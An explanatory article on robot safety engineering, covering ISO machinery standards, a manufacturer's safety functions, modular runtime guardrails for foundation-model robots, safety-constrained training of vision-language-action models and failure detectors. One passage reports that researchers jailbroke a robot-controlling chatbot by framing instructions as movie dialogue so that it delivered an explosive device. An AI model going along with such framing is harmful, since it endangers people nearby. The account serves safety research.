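# Dividing robot safety among specialised mechanisms, and the failures that fall between them

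## Robots, hazards and safety functions

Robot safety engineering is the practice of designing robots so that they do not injure people. A robot measures its surroundings, computes what to do and then moves something, and it can fail in different ways. An arm may hit a worker who steps too close. A household robot may carry out an instruction it should have refused, or repeat a useless motion for an hour while its status display shows success. No single protective device catches all of these failures, so engineers divide the work among several. Makers of industrial robots have long assigned one protective function to each danger. In a 2026 position paper, Kim and colleagues propose a related division, which they call internal modularity, for robots that run on large learned models. Each part of the safety system is responsible for its own kinds of failure.

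### From sensors to motors

Cameras, laser scanners, joint encoders and force sensors produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into an estimate of the scene, such as where a mug is and that a person two metres away is walking. Planning software divides an instruction into steps (go to the table, grasp the mug) and chooses a path for each. Many times a second, control software converts the path into motor commands and corrects any difference between the measured and intended positions. As the robot moves, the scene changes and the sensors measure it again.

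*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned control, sorts this equipment into four layers. The lowest contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system and the middleware, which passes messages between components. The third covers perception, planning and control, and the fourth contains the cloud services that train models, send updates and collect data from a fleet. Errors spread between the layers. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker fires a laser pulse at a sensor, the perception software reports an obstacle that does not exist, and the planner, working as designed on that false report, makes the robot brake hard.

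Foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks, sit mostly in the third layer. Some robots use a large language model as the planner. It turns a spoken or typed command into a plan, often written as program code, which conventional controllers then execute. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) studies robots of this type. Other robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to motion commands. According to Feng and colleagues, such end-to-end models now control high-level behaviour that separate task-specific programs used to handle. A VLA need not produce a scene estimate or a written plan along the way, so an engineer assessing the robot's safety may have neither to check.

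### Hazard, failure mode, safe state, coverage

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the general standard for machine design. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot pan or a moving robot arm. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a hot pan in a locked, empty kitchen is a hazard with almost no risk.

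A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component or behaviour goes wrong. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects a person crossing a line, has at least two. It can signal when nobody is there, which wastes production time, or fail to detect a person, which is dangerous. The definition here includes behaviour because ISO's is narrower. ISO defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and notes that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. For robots whose planner is a neural network, that exclusion would leave out most of what can go wrong.

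A safety function, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, is a machine function that serves only to reduce one identified risk. ISO 12100 defines the term more broadly, as any function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. When a safety function intervenes, it brings the robot into a safe state. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes two ways of reaching a safe state after a failure. A fail-silent design excludes the failed component from operation, while a fail-operational design reaches a safe state and keeps the original function running. For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe state is usually standstill, though designers must still consider what happens to a raised load if the power fails. A walking humanoid, however, falls over if its motors lose power.

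Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that at least one mechanism detects and handles in time:

coverage = rate of dangerous failures handled in time ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Machine builders use a narrower version of this ratio, called diagnostic coverage, for faults inside the safety electronics. Keyence's *PL Parameters* gives the usual bands: below 60% counts as none, 60 to 90% as low, 90 to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. The wider ratio covers the behaviour of the whole robot, and its terms "in time" and "all" are easy to underrate. A detector must recognise a collision course before the collision to count as "in time", and measuring coverage of "all" dangerous failures requires knowing what they are.

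### Harm without a broken part

Gleirscher and Kugele consider a mobile warehouse robot with no defective parts, whose designers gave it no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. Suppose the scanner correctly measures the position of a worker standing beside the aisle, the planner computes a path that clears that position, and the controller follows the path to the centimetre. If the worker then takes one step sideways into the path, the robot hits them, and testing each component afterwards would reveal no fault.

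Gleirscher and Kugele concede that a missing feature may count as a systematic fault, meaning a mistake made in development rather than a part that wore out. Even so, monitoring the health of components would not have prevented this accident, because the danger arose when a correctly working robot met an ordinary human movement. Feng and colleagues distinguish three traditions of safety. Functional safety deals with component and software faults, physical safety limits the force of contact between robots and people, and behavioural safety covers hazards that come from a robot's own decisions in an open, partly observed world. They describe behavioural safety as the newest and least codified of the three.

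### How industry divides the work

ISO 12100 prescribes five actions in a fixed order. The designer

1. determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse,
2. identifies the hazards and the situations in which people meet them,
3. estimates the risk of each,
4. decides which risks need reducing,
5. eliminates the hazard or reduces its risk by protective measures.

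ISO assumes that any hazard on a machine will eventually lead to harm unless someone takes protective measures. Under its approach, designers first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine itself, then add safeguards, and finally use warnings and instructions to deal with the remaining risk.

When a safeguard depends on the control system, a second standard, ISO 13849-1, governs how reliable it must be. The designer judges whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they have a reasonable chance of avoiding the harm or very little. A decision tree, which Certifico reproduces, turns these answers into a required performance level from a to e. For example, a serious injury, rare exposure and little chance of avoiding the harm give level d. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the range of dangerous failures per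 hour for each level, and the right-hand column below gives the inverse.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

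For one robot running day and night, level d means a dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, the same function would fail dangerously somewhere every 100 to 1,000 hours. Such a failure removes the protection, but an injury follows only if someone needs that protection before a technician notices the failure.

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, lists what the designer must now write down for every safety function, along with a reliability figure. The list includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction that leads to the safe state, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function must be active and the conditions for restarting. The designer must also decide which function takes priority when two functions trigger conflicting reactions at once.

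For industrial robots, a third standard, ISO 10218, fills in much of this sheet in advance. Its 2011 edition required level d for almost every function. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function, as a member of the responsible ISO committee explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The emergency stop needs level c. The protective stop needs level d, as does reduced speed, which caps the robot at 250 mm per second or less. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a separate class and usually need only level b. Since 7 September 2026 the standard has been harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive, so robots built to it are presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers.

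### One manufacturer's list

RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* shows the method's result for one product, a modular robot. The undated document lists six safety functions, SF0 to SF5, all at performance level d.

| Function | What triggers it | Automatic mode | Set-up mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF0 Emergency stop | Someone presses a stop button | active | active |
| SF1 Safeguard stop | An external device such as a light curtain or door switch; restart needs the reset button | active | disabled |
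| SF2 Safeguard stop with optional automatic reset | An external device such as a laser scanner; the robot can resume by itself | active | disabled |
| SF3 Three-position enabling device | The operator's hand-held switch leaves its middle position | disabled | active |
| SF4 Mode selection | Someone turns the key switch | stops the robot at each change | stops the robot at each change |
| SF5 Robot stop output | A stop through SF0, SF1 or SF2; signals the stop to other equipment | active | active, for SF0 |

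The robot can stop in two ways. When a safety function triggers, the controller brings the arm to an orderly stop and cuts power to the drives after 300 milliseconds. When the safety system detects an error in itself, it cuts the power immediately, presumably because a faulty controller can't be relied on to manage an orderly stop.

Suppose a technician is using set-up mode to teach the robot a new task, and a colleague walks in through the cell door. A door switch wired to SF1 would stop the arm in automatic mode, but the controller ignores that switch in set-up mode. The arm keeps moving until the technician notices and lets go of the enabling device or someone reaches an emergency stop. The colleague's safety then depends on another person's attention and on the manual's instruction to stay clear of the working area.

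So the protection on this robot depends on its operating mode, and the safeguard stop is active only in some modes. RobCo treats switching modes as a hazard in itself. SF4 triggers an emergency stop whenever the mode changes, so that the arm never moves while one set of protections replaces another, and a key restricts switching to authorised people. This agrees with the current edition of ISO 13849-1, under which, as DGUV notes, mode selection is itself a safety function if it enables or disables others.

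Protection also depends on how the robot is installed. If the customer connects no external device, RobCo allows an installer to disable SF1 and SF2 by bridging their inputs with two jumper wires each. Both functions are still listed at performance level d, although they no longer protect anyone. A performance level describes how rarely the safety circuit fails, regardless of whether a device is connected to it.

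### When the list of hazards stays open

All of this depends on the first of the five actions, fixing the limits of the machine. A designer can write down the limits of a robot that stacks boxes in a fenced cell. A household robot that plans with a language model may be given an instruction such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", an example from Obi and colleagues. Whether that is dangerous depends on the daughter's age, the cup and what is on the floor, none of which the designer knows. Two hundred household objects, twenty actions and five kinds of person already make 20,000 combinations, without counting the layout of the rooms.

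Obi and colleagues wrote a library of hazard templates, starting from ISO 13482, a safety standard that they apply to domestic robots. They state that no such library can anticipate every hazard in an open-ended home. When their software identifies a hazard without a matching template, it holds the command back and asks the user to help create one. The library therefore grows while the robot is in use, unlike a risk assessment signed before delivery. However, the software still has to notice a hazard before it can ask for a new template.

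The standards have the same limit in their scope. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It doesn't cover consumer products, service robots in public places or the mobility of arms on mobile platforms. Performance levels describe how a control system performs a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", according to the definition quoted by IDEC, a maker of control components. The software chapter of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, according to DGUV, so it gives designers no specific guidance on how to qualify a neural network as a safety function. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) also finds that safety standards lag behind the technology. Some standards are being revised, including ISO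 12100, a new draft of which was open for public comment until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

The old method is still useful for hazards that do not depend on the task. A cap of 250 mm per second limits an arm's speed whatever instruction it is following, and Feng and colleagues are right to treat the three safety traditions as cumulative, with behavioural safety added to interlocks and contact limits. But the cap is the same whether the arm is holding a sponge or a kitchen knife. When the danger depends on what the robot is doing and for whom, the denominator in the coverage ratio is unknown, and any percentage a manufacturer quotes can refer only to the failures someone has already thought of.

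## Dividing a robot's safety system by failure mode

A designer can list the ways a robot's software goes wrong even without being able to list every hazard in a home. The robot can misread the scene, choose a harmful plan or move too fast near a person, whether it is carrying coffee or folding laundry. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper by Kim and colleagues, assigns protective mechanisms to these kinds of failure instead of to individual hazards. It was released in February 2026 and is listed in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

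### Three kinds of safety

Kim and colleagues define action safety as keeping motion physically feasible and within constraints, such as joint limits and distances from obstacles. Decision safety concerns whether a plan suits its context. A robot that smoothly sets a hot pan down on a wooden table, without hitting anything, fails only at decision safety. Human-centred safety requires behaviour to fit human intentions, norms and expectations. A robot might keep to its limits and follow a sensible plan, fetching the right glass by a clear route, but dart past someone's shoulder and make them flinch and fall.

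Decision safety and human-centred safety together cover roughly what Feng and colleagues call behavioural safety. The scheme has no separate category for functional safety, the older concern with component faults.

Kim and colleagues propose a guardrail for robots in homes and other open settings, a set of mechanisms outside the robot's main software that monitors it at runtime and can block or change what it does. Every scene estimate, plan and motor command must pass through the guardrail before it can affect the motors. They consider several existing approaches insufficient in these settings because tasks and expectations change after delivery and the hazards cannot all be listed in advance. These approaches are verifying a system once before deployment, running everything through a single controller, and relying on an end-to-end learned policy (a trained model that chooses the robot's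 actions).

### External and internal modularity

External modularity, one of the two separations the proposal combines, keeps the guardrail independent of the models it checks. They should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures, and as little training data as possible. If a planner and its checker were trained on the same images and both learned that frosted glass is plastic, the checker would approve the planner's mistake. Kim and colleagues concede that this independence is hard to achieve when the guardrail itself uses foundation models.

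Internal modularity divides the guardrail into specialised parts, each of which handles its own failure modes and runs at its own speed. The parts need explicit interfaces that specify the form of whatever one part sends to another, such as a region of the room in metres. Their responsibilities also must not overlap, so that engineers know which part should have caught a given failure.

RobCo's list of safety functions is structured similarly, with a defined trigger and reaction for each function. But nobody can specify "inappropriate in context" as exactly as a light curtain's trigger, which is a broken beam. Kim and colleagues also don't hold strictly to non-overlap, since they call the action gate, which limits motor commands, a last line of defence against failures left over from earlier stages.

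### One command through the guardrail

The guardrail has a monitoring layer, made up of detectors that raise warnings without moving the robot, and an intervention layer containing two gates.

| Part | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring layer | Scene estimates, candidate plans and motor commands, plus readings from separate sensors | How risky or uncertain each of them is | Risk signals to both gates |
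| Decision gate | A candidate plan and the risk signals | Whether the robot may carry out the plan | The approved plan, or a request for a new plan or for clarification from the user |
| Action gate | Motor commands and the limits that currently apply | Whether each command keeps the robot within those limits | The command, altered if necessary, to the motors |

Suppose someone sitting at a table tells a household robot to hand over the bread knife. The planner, a language model, generates a plan to grasp the knife by its handle, carry it across the room and extend the arm until the person takes it. An additional depth sensor confirms where the person is sitting. A second language model reviews the plan and flags that gripping the handle will leave the blade pointing at the person. Other detectors estimate how uncertain the planner is and whether the person could predict the robot's motion.

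The decision gate compares these warnings with a threshold and blocks the plan. It leaves revising the plan to the planner, because Kim and colleagues want proposing and approving to remain separate. The planner then proposes laying the knife on the table with the handle towards the person, and the gate approves.

As the arm descends, the person reaches for the bread. The plan is still reasonable, but the next motor command would bring the gripper too close to the person's hand. The action gate replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the required distance, an operation control engineers call projection onto a safe set. It would do this under any plan, including one the decision gate had approved by mistake.

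With a VLA, the lack of a written plan leaves the decision gate idle, and most of the work falls to the action gate.

### Reasons for dividing the work

A collision-avoidance filter works with distances and speeds. It can keep the gripper 30 cm from a hand, but handing over a knife blade-first may require almost the same arm motion as handing it over handle-first, so the filter cannot distinguish them by distance alone. Judging the handover requires knowledge of what knives do and how people grip them, which a language model is more likely to have.

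A language model, however, may need a second or more to respond. Even at the industrial standard's reduced speed of 250 mm per second, an arm travels 25 cm in one second, most of a 30 cm clearance. A simple filter that runs every ten milliseconds lets the arm move only 2.5 mm between checks. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences for VLAs, warn that when milliseconds matter, a correct decision can be useless if the intervention comes late. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their decision gate may be slow, and suggest that the action gate make cautious adjustments while the decision gate finishes reasoning.

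Division also makes maintenance easier. Engineers can test, replace or update one part without retraining the whole guardrail. If a better language model appears, they can install it as the plan reviewer and leave the action gate's code alone. Earlier test results for the action gate still hold if the new reviewer's outputs mean the same thing as the old one's. But if the new reviewer reports uncertainty on a different scale, the action gate may start to keep smaller distances. Engineers therefore have to retest the combination as well as the new part.

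### The hot pan

To illustrate how the parts work together, Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter. A child comes in and moves towards the robot's planned path. If the decision gate applies a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it rejects the plan and the robot freezes. Standstill is the usual safe state for an industrial arm, but here it leaves the robot holding a hot pan near a moving child.

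In their improved version, the monitoring layer converts the warning "hot object near child" into a region around the child that the robot must not enter. The region moves with the child and has a radius of 1.0 m because the pan is hot; the radius would be 0.3 m if collision were the only danger. The action gate has no representation of burns, but it can enforce this distance. Kim and colleagues call the conversion representation alignment, meaning that one part supplies information in a form the next part can use directly.

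The decision gate then lets the robot continue as long as the action gate confirms that the robot can keep the larger distance. It rejects the plan or calls a person only if the action gate reports that no permitted motion exists. This approach, called conservatism allocation, places caution in the mechanism that can apply it most precisely. Otherwise each mechanism adds its own safety margin, and together these can leave the robot unable to act. In the example, the robot slows down, takes a wider route and sets the pan down farther away.

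The two distances are illustrations, but the choice between them matters. A circle of radius 1.0 m covers 3.1 square metres, eleven times as much as one of radius 0.3 m. In a kitchen with two metres between the counters, the smaller radius would leave 70 cm free on either side of a child standing in the middle, and the larger would leave nothing. Unless the robot could back away, it would again stand still with a hot pan, waiting for help, so the example ends well only if there is a free surface elsewhere.

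It also depends on the monitoring layer detecting that the pan is hot, which an ordinary camera image may not show. If the layer misses the heat, the action gate will work as designed but enforce the wrong distance. One remedy is a better sensor. Li and colleagues' Safe-Night VLA adds thermal and depth images to the usual colour images, giving the model information about physical conditions that colour alone doesn't show.

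### The gap between necessary and sufficient

Kim and colleagues report no experiment, so their claim that modular guardrails are necessary depends on reasoning and on examples like the hot pan. The conference version adds "Position" to the front of the title and describes the work as a position paper in the abstract, but the abstract's argument is the same as in February.

The paper presents each example as an existence proof of a failure that neither the model's own safety training nor a single type of check can handle. One such case refutes the view that a single type of check always suffices. But it doesn't show that a divided guardrail would handle most failures, or even that its parts would work together as intended, and no measurement supports the paper's claim of "systematic coverage".

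The hot-pan example is also weak support for dividing the safety system. The robot that freezes already has a divided guardrail, and it freezes because its decision gate applies a rule without input from the action gate. Better coordination between the gates solves the problem, but a single mechanism with data on the pan's temperature, the child's position and the available routes could have selected the same detour.

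To show that a modular guardrail is necessary, Kim and colleagues would have to rule out an undivided guardrail that is external to the model but handles every type of failure itself. Many arguments for guardrails do not address this question. For example, the fact that someone can trick a planner is a reason to check its plans from outside, but it does not settle whether the checker should have one part or several. The case for dividing the guardrail rests mainly on reaction times, differences in the knowledge that each check needs, and ease of testing. These are good engineering reasons, but they do not prove that no other design would work.

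The authors say the guardrail won't make foundation models intrinsically safer, and they describe it as a complement to retraining.

### Training safety into the model

Other researchers try to change what the robot wants to do in the first place. SafeVLA, a method from 2025 that Li and colleagues review, trains a VLA to earn as much reward as possible for completing tasks while keeping its safety costs within a budget:

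maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the task reward at step t, cₜ is the cost of any safety violation at that step, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. E is the average over many runs, and d is the budget. SafeVLA can use several costs, each with its own budget. The robot needs no separate filter in operation, because training has pushed it towards safer behaviour.

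The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the average across runs. With a budget of 1, a policy that completes 99 runs without a violation and has one accident scored at 100 still meets it. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes an external safety layer for VLAs, likewise objects that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective to trade against reward instead of a hard limit. Retraining also needs a lot of computation and is difficult to apply to existing models, whereas an external layer needs no training of the VLA.

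Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to repair the soft constraint without going back to a runtime filter. They begin with a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in a safe state and negative in a violation, and define the value of a state s₀ as

V(s₀) = max over policies of [min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)]

The value is the worst margin the robot will meet if it behaves as safely as it can. A robot that needs 30 cm to brake and is 20 cm from a wall has a positive margin now but a negative value, because it can no longer avoid a collision. During training, a second network called a critic estimates this value. Where the estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe, the training update uses only the task reward. Elsewhere it uses only the safety estimate, so the robot learns to recover. After training, the developers discard the critic, and the robot runs a single policy.

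The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, and labelling them all by hand would take too long. A vision-language model therefore rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Tayal and Nambi calibrate the ratings with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

They tested the method in five simulated environments, with 200 runs in each. They class VisionCBF, a comparison method from earlier work, as a runtime filter for a fixed policy, so it roughly stands in for an action gate. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal without any violation, followed by the average safety cost per run.

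| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car around obstacles | 22%, 2.66 | 18%, 1.31 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Driving a small robot through a cluttered room | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Navigating a household | 59%, 1.82 | 24%, 1.22 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Fetching household objects | 34%, 8.98 | 18%, 6.34 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.50 |

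ShieldVLA beats SafeVLA on every task. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction in safety cost of 57%, but their table gives about 47% when the reductions are averaged across tasks, or 55% when the costs are added up first. ShieldVLA's costs are clearly lower than the filter's on three tasks and about the same on the car task and household navigation, where the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. In household navigation, the filter also completes only 24% of runs cleanly, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA. This is fair evidence that training can achieve more than correcting an untrained policy's commands at the last moment.

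ShieldVLA is poor evidence that a robot can do without a guardrail. Even on its best task, it failed to finish or committed a violation in about a third of runs, and its average safety cost was above zero on every task. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in the cluttered room, that cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7, though SafeVLA's rose to 22.7. They attribute the smaller rise to the critic becoming more cautious and steering the robot into recovery, but this is hard to reconcile with the robot no longer having a critic when it operates. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots. They also say that training needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to obtain when unsafe events are very rare.

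Guardrails make a robot safer in deployment, but they do not teach the VLA to avoid actions that cause harm many steps later. If the VLA proposes reaching across a glass vase, a guardrail will deflect the arm, but the VLA will propose the same reach next time. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses this problem in training. It uses a video world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after a given action, to estimate progress and collision risk, so the VLA can learn from predicted accidents.

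Supporters of guardrails reply that people will deliberately look for ways around the training. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails because attackers can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an account of that work from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes how researchers framed instructions as movie dialogue and persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. Li and colleagues describe a related problem in VLAs, where a model may be almost certain to produce a written refusal while unsafe movements remain probable enough for the robot to make one. This mismatch is an objection to safety training confined to text. It is a weaker objection to SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, which train the movements themselves, but the tests of ShieldVLA covered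 altered colours and lighting, not deceptive instructions.

The two approaches disagree mainly about whether training can make the filter redundant, and the simulated results don't suggest that it can yet. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides robot safety into three periods: before deployment, between deployment and an incident, and after an incident. Safety training belongs to the first period and Kim and colleagues' guardrail to the second, so a robot can have both. Kim and colleagues also suggest that upstream models could learn to stop proposing actions that the gates keep rejecting. Their architecture is less useful in the third period. Kojima and colleagues point out that an emergency stop may be enough in a factory, but in a home the people and the robot have to carry on after an accident.

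### Hazards on a spectrum

Dividing a guardrail by failure mode assumes that engineers can tell the failure modes apart. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) see no clear line between physical safety and semantic safety, which covers common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and do. They place both on a spectrum whose two axes are how much a safety judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the violation and the harm.

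A robot arm about to hit someone's hand is at the physical end of the range. The danger can be recognised from positions and speeds alone, and the injury is immediate. Sinha and colleagues give an example near the semantic end, in which a robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The handover can be gentle and accurate, and the child can still choke afterwards. They leave open whether the two ends need separate techniques or one set of methods can cover the whole range.

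Their axes partly support the division that Kim and colleagues propose. If hazards that take a lot of context to recognise usually cause harm more slowly, a slow decision gate has time to assess them, and the action gate can handle the fast ones that need little context. The hot pan is a difficult exception because a burn is as immediate as a collision, but recognising the danger requires knowing that the pan is hot and that the person is a child.

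Representation alignment is a reasonable answer for that middle region because it turns a judgement about context into a distance that a fast mechanism can enforce. It only works for hazards that can be expressed as a distance or a speed. A keep-out radius cannot express the need to cut a blueberry, for example. This cooperation between the parts also makes responsibility harder to divide. The monitoring layer has to recognise the heat, the decision gate has to permit the detour and the action gate has to keep the distance, so any of the three may be at fault if the child is burned.

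There is some evidence for unified methods. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) built guardrails that predict where an AI system's actions are leading and replace risky actions with safe ones. They used the same control-theoretic approach to avoid collisions in simulated driving and bankruptcy in simulated e-commerce, which shows that a technique from physical control can also work for non-physical harm. But these were separate problems, each with a recognisable bad outcome. A household robot faces physical and semantic hazards at the same time, and nobody can list all the semantic ones. Sinha and colleagues suspect that guardrails may themselves have to become "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as that of the robots they protect, which would make them much harder to test than a speed limit.

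Sinha and colleagues also warn about the interfaces between layers in modular designs. Two layers that represent the world differently or run at different speeds can together produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose the monitoring layer updates the child's position twice a second while the action gate runs a hundred times a second. The gate may then use a position that is half a second old, and a child walking at one metre per second could be 50 cm away from it, which is half the hot-pan margin. A VLA avoids some of these hand-made interfaces by learning its own internal representations, but it loses the readable plan.

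## Detecting different kinds of failure in a learned policy

If a VLA doesn't write out a plan, a guardrail cannot review one, but the guardrail's monitoring layer can still use other evidence, such as the motions the model predicts, the values inside its network and the video of what the robot has done so far. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of giving each type of failure in a learned policy its own detector, and its monitor, Sentinel, has two detectors.

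### Erratic motion and steady failure

Sentinel monitors diffusion policies, networks that learn a task from demonstrations and produce motions by gradually turning random numbers into a sequence of actions. Because the starting numbers are random, the same scene can lead to different motions. If some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy can pass on either side, so variation alone doesn't mean the policy is failing.

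Agia and colleagues divide failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the policy's successive predictions contradict each other, and the arm may start left, swerve right and hit an obstacle. In a task progression failure, the predictions agree but the arm does not complete the task. It stalls, drifts away or smoothly puts an object down in the wrong place. Erratic motion can knock things over at once, so its detector has to be fast, whereas a stalled arm usually leaves time for a slower check.

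In both cases, "failure" means not finishing the task within a time limit, whether or not the robot causes harm. An arm that stalls safely counts as a failure, and one that crushes a box's lid while closing it can count as a success. Sentinel's detection rates therefore do not measure coverage, which concerns only dangerous failures.

### Comparing successive predictions

The detector for erratic failures is called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It relies on the policy predicting further ahead than the robot moves before the next prediction. In a simulated box-closing task it works like this:

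1. The policy predicts the next 16 actions, and the robot carries out the first 4.
2. The policy predicts 16 actions again from new sensor data. The first 12 cover the same moments as the 12 unused actions from the previous prediction.
3. The software draws a batch of 32 possible predictions each time instead of one, and calculates a statistical distance between the old and new batches over the 12 shared actions.
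4. It adds this distance to a running total.
5. When the total exceeds a threshold, the detector raises a warning.

One of the distances the researchers tried, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

where k is the similarity of two action sequences, from 1 for identical ones to almost 0 for very different ones. Suppose half of the old batch passes an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the new batch has the same split, each mean is about 0.5 and D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, even though many individual pairs differ. If the whole old batch goes left and the whole new batch goes right, D is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

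A simpler version compared the plan in progress with the closest new sample. On boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it raised false alarms in 73% of successful runs, compared with 7% for STAC. The running total also helps, because slight, persistent jitter can add up and trigger a warning even if no single distance looks unusual.

The researchers set the threshold by recording 50 successful runs of each simulated task and choosing a value above the final totals of about 95% of them. These runs have to come from the policy itself. False alarms rose sharply when the researchers calibrated on the original demonstrations instead, which they attribute to the policy reaching states that the demonstrations do not contain. Someone also has to remove runs that succeeded in an unacceptable way, because if the calibration set includes a run that damaged the box, the detector may treat similar damage as normal.

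### What the false-alarm bound guarantees

This way of setting a threshold belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. It uses only the ranking of the scores and makes no assumption about their distribution. Take M calibration runs and one new successful run under the same conditions. The new run's final total is equally likely to occupy any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. To limit false alarms to a share δ of successful runs, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration total, where

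k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 runs and δ = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-largest total. A new run exceeds it only if it ranks 50th or 51st out of 51, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Since a statistical distance is never negative, the running total cannot fall, so a run that crosses the threshold at any moment also ends above it. The bound therefore covers the whole run, not just one check.

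It needs enough runs, however. With ten runs, k would be 11, but there are only ten totals. The highest threshold available is the largest of those totals, which supports a bound of 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues again used the 95% level in their test on a real robot, but they had only ten calibration runs, so the theory supports a bound of about 9% there at best.

The false-alarm bound applies to successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. If someone moves the robot to another kitchen, the bound may no longer hold, even for tasks the robot completes. It also doesn't measure how many failures the detector catches, since a detector that never raises a warning would satisfy it. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so one particular set can produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the bound.

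Because the five per cent bound on false alarms applies to each run, a household robot that completes a hundred small tasks a day could raise five false alarms daily and still be within it.

### A vision-language model as the second detector

Sentinel detects failures of progress by sending the video of the run so far, sampled at roughly one frame per second, to a vision-language model. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike. The model first writes questions about the video and answers them. It then assesses whether the robot can still finish in time and ends with one word, "ok" or "failure". In the experiments, Sentinel queried the model twice per run.

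GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because steady failures seldom need an immediate response, although a slow detector can itself leave a gap in safety coverage.

The model needs the video. GPT-4o classified every successful box-closing run as a failure when given only the latest image, but its false-alarm rate fell to 9% with video. Performance also depended heavily on the combination of model and task. GPT-4o was the most reliable model for closing the box, but in another simulated task, covering an object with a cloth, it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 16%, and a majority vote over three different prompts reduced this to 7%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent across tasks. Because false alarms occur on successful runs, a developer can check for them before deployment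 without any recorded failures.

### Results for the pair

Sentinel raises a warning if either detector does. The table shows the share of failures detected, followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Task | STAC | Video model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mainly erratic failures (simulated) | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Closing a box, mainly failures of progress (simulated) | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
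| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

Agia and colleagues pool the results of the two tests on failures of progress. STAC alone detected 44% of the failures, while the pair detected 93%, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. STAC's results differed greatly between the two tests. With the cloth, the policy typically let go too early in one smooth movement, and STAC missed almost all of these failures. With the box, it detected about two thirds.

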